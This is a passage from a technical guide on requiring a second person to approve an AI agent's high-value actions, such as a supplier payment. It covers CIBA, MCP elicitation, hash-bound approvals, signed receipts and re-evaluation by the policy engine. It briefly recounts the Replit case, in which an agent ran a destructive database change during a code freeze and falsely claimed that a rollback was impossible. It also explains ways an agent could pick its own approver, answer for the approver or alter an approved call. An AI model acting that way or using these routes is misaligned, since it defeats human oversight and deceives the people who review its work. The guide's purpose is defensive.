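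Elicitation also has a URL mode for sensitive interactions that must not pass through the client. The client gives its user a link to an external page, which could belong to the approval service and require a login. Alice would receive the link and could forward it to Bob. According to the Model Context Protocol proposal for this mode, the client's access token doesn't change, so the agent wouldn't gain Bob's permissions. But Alice would choose who received the link, so the approval service should contact Bob itself and give Alice a page that only shows the status of her request.

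The payment server can still use MCP to track a long wait. The Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement of the revision recommends that a server carry information between calls by returning a handle, which the model passes back as an argument. The server could return the approval request's identifier as this handle. Because the model can see the identifier, the server must not accept it as proof of approval.

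### Products that pause the agent

The documentation for **Auth0**, a login service, shows how to wrap a tool so that each call triggers a CIBA request. In its example, an agent shops online, and a function called `userID` returns the identifier of the logged-in user. That user gets a push notification asking whether to buy the product, and if they agree, the tool receives an access token for the shop. For Alice's payment, this would be strong confirmation because it uses a separate device, but the answer would still come from Alice rather than a second person.

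If Bob had enrolled his phone, a developer could make `userID` return his identifier. The tool would then receive a token that Bob had authorized, with the problems described above. The function can also read the tool's arguments, which the model writes, so the agent would choose its own approver if the developer took the approver's name from an argument.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) distinguishes confirmation by the end user from review by someone else. In *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, AWS recommends two options for interactive uses where the end user is also the approver. User confirmation pauses an Amazon Bedrock agent and returns the proposed function and its parameters to the application for a yes or no. Return of control hands the whole function call to the application, which can ask the user, change the parameters or reject the call. Both options therefore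 suit Alice's confirmation better than Bob's approval.

AWS recommends a callback in Step Functions, its workflow service, for separate reviewers. The workflow pauses and issues a task token that identifies the waiting step. An approval application receives this token, shows Bob the request, and reports his answer by calling `SendTaskSuccess` or `SendTaskFailure`. The application holds the credentials for these calls, so Bob doesn't need access to the workflow service.

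This arrangement can meet all four conditions if the company configures it properly. The agent must not have permission to make the callback, or it could report success for its own payment if it learned the task token. The approval application must also require a login and exclude the initiators.

**Agent frameworks.** Developers can also build a pause with functions in the framework that runs the agent. Wang and colleagues describe LangChain's `interrupt()`, with which a person can approve, edit or reject a tool call, and checkpoint reviews in Microsoft Agent Framework, where the reviewer can add comments. A simplified version of such a pause is:

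```python
answer = pause("Pay 48,000 euros to this supplier?")

if answer == "approve":
    pay(invoice)
```

The framework waits at `pause` until the application provides an answer. Here the answer is the text "approve", whether it comes from Bob, Alice or a script. The application must authenticate the person and check their eligibility before it resumes the agent, and it must prevent the agent from resuming itself. If Bob uses the edit option, he counts as an initiator and can no longer approve the payment.

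Some teams send the approval request to a chat channel. McGuinness criticizes a common version in which someone glances at a Slack message and clicks "approve", and a developer or script then changes a setting to let the agent continue. The approval isn't tied to the original denial, and the changed setting may become a permanent exception that nobody reviews.

Chat is still a convenient way to notify Bob. The message can link to the approval service, where he logs in and answers. If a button in the chat submits the answer, the service has to verify which account pressed it and match that account to a person. The service should never accept a chat message saying "approved" as approval, especially if the agent can post in the channel.

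### Timeouts, escalation and absence

A prompt on a phone may expire long before Bob has had a reasonable chance to answer. Ping Identity's CIBA requests last 120 seconds by default and at most 300. Auth0's requests last 300 seconds by default, according to its Python code in Debian's *back_channel_login.py*. If Bob took six hours to answer, the service would need 72 consecutive five-minute prompts. The service should send him an ordinary notification first and start the CIBA request only when he opens the payment and is ready to answer.

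The service must also treat an expired prompt differently from a refusal. If Bob didn't respond, it can send another prompt, up to a set limit. If he refused, further prompts would pressure him to agree just to stop the interruptions.

If an approval could take a long time, the software should save the agent's state and resume it later instead of keeping the process waiting. Auth0 offers a blocking mode but considers it useful only during development, because the process could crash or time out before the user responds. AWS warns that its AgentCore Runtime ends a session after 15 minutes of unanswered health checks, and a process that is blocked waiting for a reviewer may not answer them.

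The approval itself needs a separate deadline. In Step Functions, the company could give Bob four hours and then ask his deputy:

```json
"AskFinanceManager": {
  "Type": "Task",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:states:::sns:publish.waitForTaskToken",
  "Parameters": {
    "TopicArn": "arn:aws:sns:eu-west-1:123456789012:payment-approvals",
    "Message": {
      "request_id.$": "$.request_id",
      "task_token.$": "$$.Task.Token"
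    }
  },
  "TimeoutSeconds": 14400,
  "Catch": [
    { "ErrorEquals": ["States.Timeout"], "Next": "AskDeputy" },
    { "ErrorEquals": ["States.ALL"], "Next": "RefusePayment" }
  ],
  "Next": "RequestNewDecision"
}
```

The topic is fixed in the workflow, so the agent can't send the request to a different approval application. If Bob refuses, the application reports a failure and the workflow goes to `RefusePayment`. If Bob approves, the workflow requests a new authorization decision before making the payment. The `AskDeputy` step would look similar, except that its timeout would also lead to `RefusePayment`.

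AWS advises against approval workflows with no timeout or escalation path because they can leave an agent waiting indefinitely. It suggests escalating to other reviewers or to management and, if nobody responds, normally blocking the operation. With Bedrock's user confirmation and return of control, the developer has to build the timeout and escalation into the calling application.

Escalation can easily send the request to the wrong person. Many companies would escalate to the requester's manager, but Alice's manager is Carol, the other initiator. The approval service must check each new recipient's eligibility, just as it checked Bob's.

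If Bob refuses, the service should close the request for everyone, because otherwise Alice could keep it open until it reached a more agreeable approver. She may correct the payment and submit it again, but the next approver should be able to see that Bob refused the earlier version. The service must also reject any approval that arrives after the final deadline.

When Bob plans to be away, the service can send requests straight to his deputy. It should get the dates from Bob or the personnel system, because Alice could otherwise avoid his review by reporting him absent. She can still wait for his holiday if she thinks the deputy is less careful. The company can look for this pattern if it logs when the service contacted each reviewer, when the reviewer responded, and when the service escalated the request. AWS recommends recording these events along with the reviewer's identity.

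If an approver is unexpectedly absent, the company could instead notify all eligible finance managers at once and accept the first answer. This avoids waiting for one person, but each manager may assume that another will handle the request. Naming one person first and escalating after a few hours makes it clearer who is responsible. Either way, the payment stays blocked until someone approves it.

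### Comparing the channels

The best choice for Alice's payment is an approval service that selects Bob, notifies him and requires him to log in. The other channels can support this service, but most don't meet all the conditions by themselves.

| Channel | Whose answer it collects | Approver logs in separately | Agent cannot submit the answer | Agent and initiators cannot choose the approver | Silence means refusal |
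|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-up authentication of the agent's user | Alice's | No, only Alice logs in | Yes, if the login needs something the agent lacks | No, Alice is the only person asked | Yes, the service keeps refusing the call |
| CIBA request from the agent | The person in the hint | Yes | Yes, but the agent receives that person's token | No, the agent supplies the hint | Yes, the request expires |
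| CIBA request from the approval service | Bob's | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the service ignores the agent's suggestions | Yes, the request expires |
| AARP with an approval service | The person the service selects | Yes, if the service requires it | Yes, if the agent cannot log in as an approver | Yes, if the service ignores the agent's suggestions | Yes, the denial stands |
| MCP elicitation through a form | Alice's, or whatever the client sends | No | No | No | Yes, if the server requires an answer |
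| MCP elicitation through a link | The person who opens the link | Yes, if the page requires it | Yes, if the agent cannot log in to the page | No, Alice decides who gets the link | Yes, if the server waits for the approval |
| Bedrock user confirmation or return of control | Usually the end user's | Depends on the application | Depends on the application | No, when the end user is the approver | Depends on the application |
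| Step Functions with an approval application | The reviewer's | Yes, if the application requires it | Yes, if the agent lacks permission for the callback | Yes, if the company controls the routing | Yes, if every timeout leads to another reviewer or a refusal |
| Pause function in an agent framework | Anyone the application accepts | Depends on the application | Depends on who can resume the agent | Depends on the application | Yes, if the application never resumes with a default approval |
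| Reply in a chat channel | The account that replies | Only through the chat login | No, if the agent can post a reply that counts | No, if Alice chooses the channel or the person | Yes, if the software waits for a reply |

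## Showing the approver the exact call and binding the approval to it

After Bob logs in and opens the request, his answer protects the company only if the payment on his screen is the one the company makes. The screen may describe a different payment from the one in the agent's call, so trusted software has to generate the description from the call. The call may also change after Bob approves it, so his approval has to be bound, or tied, to one exact version of it.

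*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) defines both requirements. Under effect binding, a call may run only if its hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, matches the hash in the approval, and the approver's signature must cover that hash. Under trusted rendering, trusted code must generate everything on the approval screen from the call, except for one area labeled as the agent's own explanation, and different calls must produce different screens. The researchers could measure binding in eight agent runtimes, and in four of those, the call that ran could differ from the approved one.

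### What the approval has to name

An approval leaves open whatever it doesn't name. The table shows what could change in Alice's payment after Bob approved it.

| The approval names | What can change without a new approval |
|---|---|
| The agent's session | Everything, including which tool the agent calls |
| The tool | The supplier, the account and the amount |
| The tool, the supplier and the amount | The bank account and the currency |
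| The tool and every argument | The person for whom the agent is paying |
| The tool, every argument and that person | Nothing in the call |

The bank account is the most obvious omission, because a payment can name the right supplier and still go to the wrong account. Minor arguments can matter too. If the payment tool has an option to save the account as the supplier's default, an approval that leaves out this option could let the agent redirect payments for every later invoice. Including all the arguments is safer than asking a developer to predict which ones are harmless.

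The approval needs to name the requester because the company chose Bob as approver for his independence from this request. Suppose he approves a payment for Alice, but it fails for a technical reason, and the next day Bob asks the agent to pay the same invoice. The tool and arguments are identical, so if the approval doesn't name Alice, the system could apply it to Bob's request, and he would have approved his own request.

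### Why the agent's summary is not enough

If Bob sees only the agent's summary, he approves a description while the PEP releases a call that he never saw. A summary such as "Monthly invoice from Example Supplies, €48,000, same as usual" is easier to read than a list of arguments, but it could be wrong. If a forged invoice has misled the agent about the bank account, the summary will probably contain the same error. The model could also make a mistake when it writes the summary.

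Lecture slides from UT Austin illustrate the problem with a July 2025 incident on Replit, a coding platform. During a code freeze, an agent ran a destructive database change that erased live records for about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. The agent then claimed that a rollback was impossible, but restoring the data worked. No human had seen the exact change before it ran, and the only record was the agent's account. The slides propose tying the approval to a hash of the prepared action.

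The agent's explanation can still help Bob, since the arguments don't tell him why Alice wants to pay. Schrock's Internet-Draft on authorization receipts allows the agent a statement of up to 280 characters. The approver's software must show it as plain text without links, separate it from the payment details, and label it as unverified. The policy engine must not relax any requirement because of the statement, since an agent could then word it to avoid scrutiny.

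### Binding Alice's payment

The PEP starts by writing the call it intercepted in a canonical form, which is a fixed way of writing the same data. For Alice's payment this could contain:

```json
{
  "acting_for": "alice@example.com",
  "agent": "payments-agent",
  "arguments": {
    "amount": "48000.00",
    "currency": "EUR",
    "invoice": "INV-2291",
    "payee_account": "DE89370400440532013000",
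    "payee_name": "Example Supplies GmbH"
  },
  "initiators": ["alice@example.com", "carol@example.com"],
  "tool": "payments.pay"
}
```

Ordinary JSON isn't suitable for hashing because programs can write the same data differently. AegisAgent, a small open-source project that controls agents' actions, needed software in Python, Go, TypeScript and Rust to compute the same hash for the same call. Its *ADR-0003* (2026) lists the usual differences: field order, spacing, number format and how special characters are written. A published standard, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, sets a rule for each. It sorts the field names and removes the spaces, so the payment above would become a single line.

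A canonical form doesn't repair ambiguous input. If a call contains the field "amount" twice, one program may read the first value and another the second. Schrock therefore requires software to reject duplicate field names. His draft also excludes non-integer numbers from signed data, and its example writes the amount as text. The company can also write the amount as text and convert it to a number when it checks Bob's limit.

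The PEP also has to fill in anything that another system would decide later. If the call leaves out the currency and the payment service supplies a default, the PEP should add that default to the canonical form. If the call identifies the supplier only by number, the PEP should look up the bank account and include it. Otherwise somebody could change the account in the supplier's record without changing the hash, and the money would go to an account that Bob never approved.

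Next, the PEP computes the hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns input of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share one. This Python program compares Alice's payment with a version that has a different account:

```python
import copy, hashlib, json

def call_hash(call):
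    text = json.dumps(call, sort_keys=True,
                      separators=(",", ":"), ensure_ascii=False)
    return hashlib.sha256(text.encode("utf-8")).hexdigest()

approved = json.load(open("call.json"))   # the payment above
changed = copy.deepcopy(approved)
changed["arguments"]["payee_account"] = "DE75512108001245126199"

print(call_hash(approved) == call_hash(changed))   # prints False
```

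The code would also print "False" if a single digit of the account number changed, but it would print "True" if only the order of the fields in the file changed, because the function sorts them. The function matches the standard for simple data like this, but a production system should use a library that implements all of it.

The approval service then generates Bob's screen from the same canonical form:

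```text
PAY A SUPPLIER

Amount            48,000.00 EUR
Payee             Example Supplies GmbH
Account           DE89 3704 0044 0532 0130 00
Invoice           INV-2291
Requested for     alice@example.com
Other initiator   carol@example.com
Agent             payments-agent

Agent's explanation (not checked):
Monthly invoice from a regular supplier.
```

The service can add labels and spaces, but it must not hide differences between calls. If it showed only the last four digits of the account or rounded the amount, two different calls could look identical. If the tool gains a new argument that the screen has no label for, the service should show the argument under its raw name or refuse the request. Otherwise, Bob would be approving something he couldn't see.

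If Bob agrees, his phone signs the call's hash together with an expiry time and a random value that the system accepts only once. Only a private key that stays on the phone can create this signature, but anyone with the matching public key, which the company keeps on file, can check it. The private key must be out of the agent's reach, or the agent could sign for Bob.

Before it releases the payment, the PEP recomputes the hash from the call it is about to send. It must not accept a hash from the agent, which could attach the approved hash to another call. Suppose the agent resumes after Bob's approval, reads the supplier's record again and finds that somebody has replaced the account. The new call has the same tool, supplier, amount and invoice, but the different account changes the hash, so the PEP refuses the call.

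An exact comparison also blocks harmless changes. If the model rewrites the call after a six-hour wait, it may shorten a payment reference, and the PEP will refuse the call. The PEP can avoid this by storing the call when it requests approval and later running the stored copy. Leaving the reference out of the hash would also prevent the refusal, but it would be a mistake.

The code that releases the call should compare it with the call the approver saw, so that no screen can bypass the check. TYPO3's *ADR-132* (2026) describes such a bypass in the website extension that later gained the second-approver setting. The extension had two screens for approving an agent's actions, but only one compared the pending calls with those the reviewer had seen. A person using the other screen could approve calls that it had never shown. The developers fixed this by using one hash function for both the display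 and the check.

They also found that if the extension failed to save the approval, it logged a warning and carried on, so a destructive call could run with no record of who had approved it. For Alice's payment, the approval service should save Bob's answer before the PEP releases any money, and the PEP should refuse the payment if the save fails.

### The precedent in EU payment rules

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) already requires banks in the European Union to bind a customer's confirmation to a particular payment. It sets technical standards for strong customer authentication, in which the customer logs in or confirms using at least two of three kinds of evidence: something they know, something they have, and a physical trait such as a fingerprint. This produces an authentication code, which the bank may accept only once.

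Article 5 adds a requirement called dynamic linking for remote electronic payments. The bank must tell the payer the amount and the payee, and the code must be specific to both. Changing either one invalidates the code, so a code issued for a €50 payment to a bookshop can't be used to send €5,000 to somebody else. The bank must also protect the information on the payer's screen from alteration throughout the process.

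The rule requires this result but doesn't prescribe a method. In a recital, the European Commission (2018) mentions one-time passwords and digital signatures as possible techniques. The European Banking Authority (EBA) was asked about hardware tokens that can't accept the letters in a bank account number. According to its answer, *Definition of payee for dynamic linking*, the code may include a meaningful part of the account number, or none of it, as long as the system still meets every condition in Article 5(1). In another answer, the EBA says the bank doesn't have to compute the code on the payer's device. A bank could keep the payment details on its own server and cancel the code if they change.

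Dynamic linking is a good model for approving an agent's calls, but it covers less than the company needs. The amount and payee are enough to describe a simple payment, but an agent's call can have many other arguments. For a batch of payments, the code only has to match the total amount and the specified payees, so it would still match if someone moved €10,000 from one supplier in the batch to another. When an agent prepares a batch, Bob's approval should cover each payee's amount.

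Dynamic linking doesn't require a second person, because the payer who confirms the payment may also have entered it. The company also can't assume that its bank applies the rule to every payment, because Article 17 allows an exemption for dedicated corporate payment systems if the authorities are satisfied that these are at least as secure. The company should bind Bob's approval in its own systems even if the bank asks for another confirmation later.

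### Microsoft's action-bound approval

Microsoft (2026) introduced its Agent Governance Toolkit in April with approval workflows that can require several approvers. Its policy engine can return "escalate", but that verdict alone doesn't ensure that the host runs the call the approver saw. On 11 June the project accepted an architecture decision record, ADR 0030, titled *Use an action-bound, fail-closed approval protocol*. "Fail-closed" means a call stays blocked if the system can't complete a check.

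Kodathala and colleagues describe a design that binds a fresh approval to a hash of the operation in canonical form. They tested Microsoft's implementation and concluded that it already does this well. The design also rules out language models as approvers, which suits a policy that requires a second person.

The host generates the approval screen and determines whether the approval happens outside the agent's machine. The design doesn't require the approver to sign the hash. For Alice's payment, the toolkit could detect a changed account, but the company would still have to ensure that Bob's screen matched the call and that the agent couldn't answer for him.

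Without Bob's signature, the evidence of his approval is a record that the company's own systems created. As with aiAuthZ's shared keys, that record won't convince an auditor who distrusts whoever runs the host.

### Authorization receipts

Schrock focuses more on evidence that an outsider can check. His draft describes the EMILIA Protocol (EP), which produces a receipt with the approver's signature. The call goes into an "action object" that contains at least the type of action, the target system, the parameters, the initiator, the policy and the time of the request. The initiator is usually the agent, so the company would have to add Alice's name for the hash to cover it.

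Bob doesn't sign the hash of this object directly. The system puts the hash into a second record, the authorization context, which for his approval might include:

```json
{
  "action_hash": "sha256:<hash of the action object>",
  "policy_hash": "sha256:<hash of the payment policy>",
  "approver": "ep:approver:bob",
  "audience": "https://payments.example.com",
  "nonce": "<random single-use value>",
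  "issued_at": "2026-10-05T15:50:00Z",
  "expires_at": "2026-10-05T16:05:00Z"
}
```

Bob signs the hash of the whole context. The `audience` field prevents another service from accepting his approval, and the `policy_hash` field prevents its use under a different version of the policy. If the company requires two approvers, each signs a separate context containing the same random identifier for that attempt. This prevents anyone from combining Bob's signature with another manager's signature from an earlier attempt. Bob also signs any refusal, so the company can prove that he refused.

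The draft classifies keys by who holds them. Schrock recommends a key that Bob's phone or security key creates and stores, and that unlocks only with a fingerprint or PIN. Where that isn't practical, a key held in ordinary software on Bob's computer is acceptable. Some older systems sign on Bob's behalf with a key that the operator holds. Receipts from these systems must carry a label, and Schrock advises treating them as the operator's claim that Bob approved.

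An approval works only once. The system that makes the payment marks the approval as used in a single indivisible step, so two simultaneous requests can't both succeed. But if the company ran two payment systems with separate records, each could accept the same approval. The `audience` field helps if the two systems have different addresses. Otherwise, they need a shared record.

After the payment, the receipt combines the call, the signed contexts and the record of use. It also includes a short series of hashes, leading to a signed summary of a log's contents, which proves that the receipt is in the log. An auditor can recompute the hashes and check the signatures offline and without the company's help. The auditor must get trustworthy copies of the approvers' public keys and the log's key independently of whoever supplied the receipt.

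Schrock describes several limits of offline checking. A receipt still passes if the company revoked Bob's key an hour after the payment. The check also can't detect whether the log's operator showed different contents to different people, or whether another system used the same approval. A valid receipt is only evidence, so the authorization server must still decide whether to allow the payment.

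A receipt also doesn't stop a payment by itself. The draft distinguishes three kinds of deployment and requires each one to declare its kind in its receipts. In the strongest, the payment system checks the approval and rejects any payment without it. A gate between the agent and the payment system is weaker, because someone who controls the gate's code can bypass it. The weakest only produces receipts for auditors and doesn't block payments. A vendor that claims to "support EP receipts" could mean any of the three.

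The proposal is still young. Schrock's new revision is dated 16 August 2026. Software written outside the project passed 164 of the project's tests in July, but the current set is larger. The preceding revision introduced a format for checking signatures before a payment, with only one reference program to verify it. A company could adopt the main ideas now, such as approver-held keys and single-use approvals, without committing to this format.

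### What Bob's signature proves

A valid signature proves that Bob's private key signed a particular hash. Anyone who has the canonical form of the call can confirm which payment that hash represents. If the key works only after a fingerprint or PIN, the signature is also good evidence that somebody unlocked the phone at that moment. The company's directory links the key to Bob, so the signature is no more reliable than its entry for him.

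The signature doesn't prove what Bob saw. A phone can sign a hash without displaying the payment it represents, and software that showed him €480 could send the phone the hash for €48,000 to sign. Schrock calls this the gravest risk in his protocol. He requires the approver's software to generate the display from the exact data that it hashes. For the largest payments, the amount and payee must also appear on a second screen that the approval service's operator didn't create. For example, the bank could send these details to Bob's phone through its own app.

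The draft offers an optional way to record what the software displayed. The software hashes the displayed text and includes the hash in the context that Bob signs, so a verifier can check whether the text matches the payment. But the hash covers the text that the software prepared, and compromised software could still have shown Bob something else.

Bob's signature cannot prove that he read or understood the payment, and neither can any check of the receipts. To measure whether people read what they sign, Schrock suggests looking for approvals that arrive too quickly for anyone to have read the request. He also proposes drills, which approvers agree to in advance, where some screens do not match the action.

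### The Citibank payment of August 2020

Three people can review the right transaction and still misunderstand it, as happened at Citibank on 11 August 2020. The bank meant to send about $7.8 million in interest to lenders of Revlon, a cosmetics company, but instead sent them almost $900 million of its own money. Judge Jesse Furman explained how this happened in *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2021), after a trial over whether the lenders could keep the money they had not returned. He ruled that they could. A federal appeals court overturned that ruling in 2022, but the dispute was about the law, not how the mistake occurred.

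Citibank required three people for the transfer: a maker, a checker and a final approver. To pay the interest, the staff entered the transaction in the bank's loan software as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. They intended to send the principal, the borrowed sum, to an internal account so it would stay in the bank. To do this, they had to enter the internal account in three fields, named "front", "fund" and "principal". The maker filled in only "principal", and all three people believed this was enough.

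The checker emailed the approver for final approval and said the principal would go to the internal account. The approver agreed. The software then showed the checker a warning that funds would leave the bank. The warning didn't include the amount, and he expected an interest payment to leave the bank, so the warning gave him no reason to stop.

Binding would not have prevented this, because the three people approved the same transaction that ran and the hashes would have matched. Signatures would only have given stronger proof that all three had approved it. The email had the same weakness as an agent's summary, even though its author was honest, because it described what he thought the transaction would do. The settings on the screen were accurate, but the reviewers had to know how the software would interpret them.

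For a tool with complicated settings, the approver therefore needs to see the result as well as the arguments. The tool's developer can provide a preview that calculates how much each account will gain or lose. The PEP should include this result in the canonical form, so that the approval covers it, and calculate it again before execution. At Citibank, such a preview would have shown almost $900 million leaving the bank. Software could also have compared that total with the $7.8 million of interest due and blocked the transfer before asking anyone to approve it.

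## Turning the approval into a fresh decision

Bob has seen the exact payment and approved it at 16:00, but the PDP refused it at 10:00. Under AARP, the profile for requestable denials, his approval doesn't overturn that refusal. *Authorization Denied Is No Longer Enough* (McGuinness) describes the result of an approval as "a fresh decision, not a standing key". The PEP has to ask the PDP again, with the approval as one of the inputs. The PDP then makes a second decision, called re-evaluation, under the policy and facts of 16:00.

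This addresses the gap between when a check is made and when somebody relies on it. McGuinness considers this gap the main failure of ticket-based access, where an approval becomes a permission that still works days later, after the reason for it has gone.

### The access request

The PDP's refusal at 10:00 was a requestable denial with the identifier `eval_7QK2M9`. To ask for approval, the PEP sends the approval service a request like this one, which omits the agent's identity:

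```json
{
  "subject": { "type": "user", "id": "alice@example.com" },
  "resource": { "type": "tool", "id": "payments.pay" },
  "action": {
    "name": "invoke",
    "properties": {
      "arguments": {
        "amount": "48000.00",
        "currency": "EUR",
        "invoice": "INV-2291",
        "payee_account": "DE89370400440532013000",
        "payee_name": "Example Supplies GmbH"
      }
    }
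  },
  "context": {
    "initiators": ["alice@example.com", "carol@example.com"],
    "bank_details_version": 17
  },
  "denial": {
    "evaluation_id": "eval_7QK2M9",
    "expires_at": "2026-10-05T10:10:00Z",
    "reason": "approval_required",
    "template": "finance_manager_approval"
  }
}
```

The `denial` object ties the request to the refusal. The approval service can use the `evaluation_id` to look up the refused query in records it shares with the PDP. If another vendor runs the service, it may not have access to those records, and it shouldn't simply trust the PEP's claim that the PDP refused this payment. In that case the PDP supplies a `binding_token`, a signed statement of what it refused, which the PEP passes on unchanged. The service verifies the signature and expiry time, and checks that the token names this service as its recipient. McGuinness also recommends giving each token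 a unique identifier so the service can detect reuse.

With either method, the service compares the request with the refused query and rejects the request if they differ. The comparison covers the subject, resource and action, including their properties except the actor. It also covers `context` fields, but only those that the PDP has declared relevant to authorization.

The scope of an approval can therefore depend on where the PEP puts the payment's arguments. If a developer puts the account and amount in `context` and the PDP doesn't declare them relevant, the request is bound only to Alice, the payment tool and the action "invoke". An approval has the same scope as its request by default, so Bob's approval of one €48,000 payment could apply to any payment the agent makes for Alice before the approval expires. Putting the arguments in the action's properties, in both the first query and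 the request, avoids this.

The PEP should also send an `Idempotency-Key` header that identifies this submission. If the connection fails and the PEP resends the request with the same key, the service should return the existing request instead of creating a second one for Bob. If the PEP reuses the key with different contents, the service must reject the request.

### Waiting for an answer

The approval service replies with a task handle, which the PEP uses to follow the request:

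```json
{
  "task": {
    "id": "arq_9TX4C2",
    "status": "pending",
    "status_endpoint": "https://approvals.example.com/requests/arq_9TX4C2",
    "expires_at": "2026-10-05T18:00:00Z"
  }
}
```

A task starts as `pending` and changes once, to `approved`, `denied`, `expired`, `cancelled` or `failed`. A request that bundles several calls can also end as `partial`, which means the calls had different outcomes. The PEP then has to read each call's result and request a new decision for each approved call. It must treat any status it doesn't recognize as not approved.

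The PEP can poll the status address. McGuinness suggests waiting a few seconds at first and gradually increasing the interval to no more than a minute. The PEP can instead register a callback address, where the service sends a message when the task ends. The service must authenticate itself when sending it. If the message contains "approved" but no usable result, the PEP must fetch the result from the status address before doing anything else.

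The PEP can save the task handle, shut down and resume later, even in a different process. The service must check on every use of the handle that the caller is authorized for this task, so having the handle is not enough to gain access. McGuinness still advises against passing the status address to the agent's user interface.

The task's `expires_at` sets Bob's deadline. Existing products set very different deadlines. According to Google Cloud's *Approve or deny grants with Privileged Access Manager*, an ordinary request expires if nobody answers it within 24 hours, and the user must then make a new one. SailPoint's *Reviewing Access* gives a default of 90 days. Ninety days may be acceptable for access to a shared folder, but nobody should be able to approve Alice's payment from a three-month-old notification.

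The PEP also needs time to fetch Bob's answer. The service may stop returning a task once it expires, so if Bob approves at 17:59, the PEP may have only one minute to fetch the answer. The service can allow more time by closing Bob's page a few minutes before the task expires.

### The second query to the PDP

After Bob approves, the status address returns:

```json
{
  "task": { "id": "arq_9TX4C2", "status": "approved" },
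  "result": {
    "mode": "reevaluate",
    "approval": {
      "id": "apr_5MD81X",
      "approved_at": "2026-10-05T16:00:00Z",
      "approved_until": "2026-10-05T16:10:00Z",
      "state": "<value signed by the approval service>"
    }
  }
}
```

The `mode` value instructs the PEP to request a new decision. It is the only mode that AARP defines, and the PEP must treat any unknown mode as no approval. The PEP copies the `approval` object without changes into the context of a new query, which otherwise has the same form as the first:

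```json
{
  "subject": { "type": "user", "id": "alice@example.com" },
  "resource": { "type": "tool", "id": "payments.pay" },
  "action": {
    "name": "invoke",
    "properties": { "arguments": "<the same five arguments>" }
  },
  "context": {
    "initiators": ["alice@example.com", "carol@example.com"],
    "bank_details_version": 17,
    "approval": {
      "id": "apr_5MD81X",
      "approved_at": "2026-10-05T16:00:00Z",
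      "approved_until": "2026-10-05T16:10:00Z",
      "state": "<value signed by the approval service>"
    }
  }
}
```

Before it can permit the payment, the PDP has to establish that:

1. the approval is genuine, by finding its identifier in trusted records or verifying the signed `state`;
2. the approval is still in force, which means that it hasn't expired and nobody has revoked or replaced it;
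3. the approval applies to this caller, subject, resource, action and relevant context;
4. current policy permits the payment.

If the PDP uses a signed `state`, it must check that the `state` names it as the recipient. Otherwise, somebody could present the approval to another PDP that trusts the same signing key. If the `state` contains its own approval identifier, that identifier must match the one alongside the `state`.

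In a company whose PDP can read the approval records, the Rego policy for payments above €10,000 might be:

```rego
package payment_decision

default allow := false

args := input.action.properties.arguments

allow if {
    data.payee_accounts[args.payee_account].status == "active"

    record := data.approvals[input.context.approval.id]
    record.status == "unused"
    time.now_ns() < record.expires_ns

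    record.subject == input.subject
    record.resource == input.resource
    record.action == input.action
    record.initiators == input.context.initiators
    record.bank_details_version == input.context.bank_details_version
}
```

The record contains copies of the values from the refused query. The PDP's software also has to check that the caller may use this approval, because the query doesn't identify the caller.

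An approval identifier does not authorize an action without these comparisons. If an attacker learns "apr_5MD81X" and attaches it to a €30,000 payment to another account, the PDP refuses because the action differs from the one in the record, even though the identifier belongs to a genuine approval from Bob. A policy that checked only whether the identifier existed would allow the payment. As an extra precaution, McGuinness advises that the PEP should not give the approval's `id` or `state` to the agent's user interface.

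Some approval protocols end with an access token instead of a new decision. McGuinness gives the OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge as an example. The draft behind it, the IETF's *Txn Challenge* (2026), notes that a service often can't tell from an access token alone whether a particular operation is acceptable. A token limited to one operation can solve this, but the service may keep accepting it until it expires, even if the company has since blocked the supplier. AARP leaves such protocols to separate extensions. If a PEP issues a token after re-evaluation, the token must not outlast the approval.

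The second query adds little overhead because, as McGuinness points out, it happens once per escalation and uses the same PDP that handled the first.

### Refusals after Bob has approved

The PDP may still return "false", and AARP defines five reasons for this. Each reason has a default next action for the PEP, which is to request a new approval, try again later or stop.

| Reason | How it could happen to Alice's payment | What the PEP does by default |
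|---|---|---|
| `approval_expired` | The PEP was offline until 16:20, or Bob revoked his approval | Requests a new approval |
| `out_of_scope` | Carol changed the supplier's bank details again after Bob approved | Requests a new approval |
| `grant_pending` | Bob's approval triggers a temporary permission in another system, which hasn't created it yet | Waits and queries the PDP again |
| `policy_denied` | The company has blocked the supplier | Stops |
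| `approval_unverifiable` | The PDP can't find the approval or verify its signature | Stops |

The PDP can add a `retry_after` value, in seconds, when the PEP should try again. To request a new approval, the PEP needs another requestable denial. If the PDP's latest denial isn't requestable, the PEP can repeat the query without the old approval to see whether the PDP will return a requestable denial.

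A developer who retries without checking the reason may repeat a query that will keep failing because the supplier is on a blocked list. Sending Bob a new request after every `grant_pending` would make him approve the same payment several times. Operators should see every `approval_unverifiable`, because it indicates either a configuration error or an attempt to use a false approval.

### Resuming from a saved call

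Pan and Hou (2026), in *Agent-First Tool APIs*, describe a different way to continue after an approval, which they built into a production system for managing work orders. When a call needs approval, the system saves a snapshot of the tool name, the parameters, the records they refer to, and the risk assessment. After the approval, it loads the snapshot and continues from where it stopped. The model doesn't write the call again, so the parameters can't change in between.

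This prevents an agent from asking for one payment and making another. But the system checks the agent's permissions before the approval step, and Pan and Hou don't describe a second check afterward. If Alice moves to another department at noon, a system that follows this description would still make her payment at 16:00. In their experiment, the agent completed 44 of 50 tasks with the new interface, compared with 32 with a conventional one. This is evidence for the interface as a whole, but they didn't test what happens when circumstances change during an approval.

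Re-evaluation detects changed circumstances, but like any exact comparison it also blocks a harmlessly rewritten call. The two methods fit together well:

| What changes while Bob decides | Snapshot only | Re-evaluation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes a different account into the call | The approved call runs | The PDP refuses | The approved call runs |
| The model shortens the payment reference | The approved call runs | The PDP refuses, although the change is harmless | The approved call runs |
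| The company blocks the supplier | The payment goes through | The PDP refuses | The PDP refuses |
| Alice loses her permission to make payments | The payment goes through | The PDP refuses | The PDP refuses |

To combine them, the PEP saves the call before it asks for approval. Afterwards it builds the second query from the saved call, but looks up the initiators and the version of the bank details again. If the PDP says yes, the PEP runs the saved call:

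```python
def resume(saved):
    reply = approval_service.get(saved.status_endpoint)
    if reply["task"]["status"] != "approved":
        return report(reply["task"]["status"])
    if reply["result"]["mode"] != "reevaluate":
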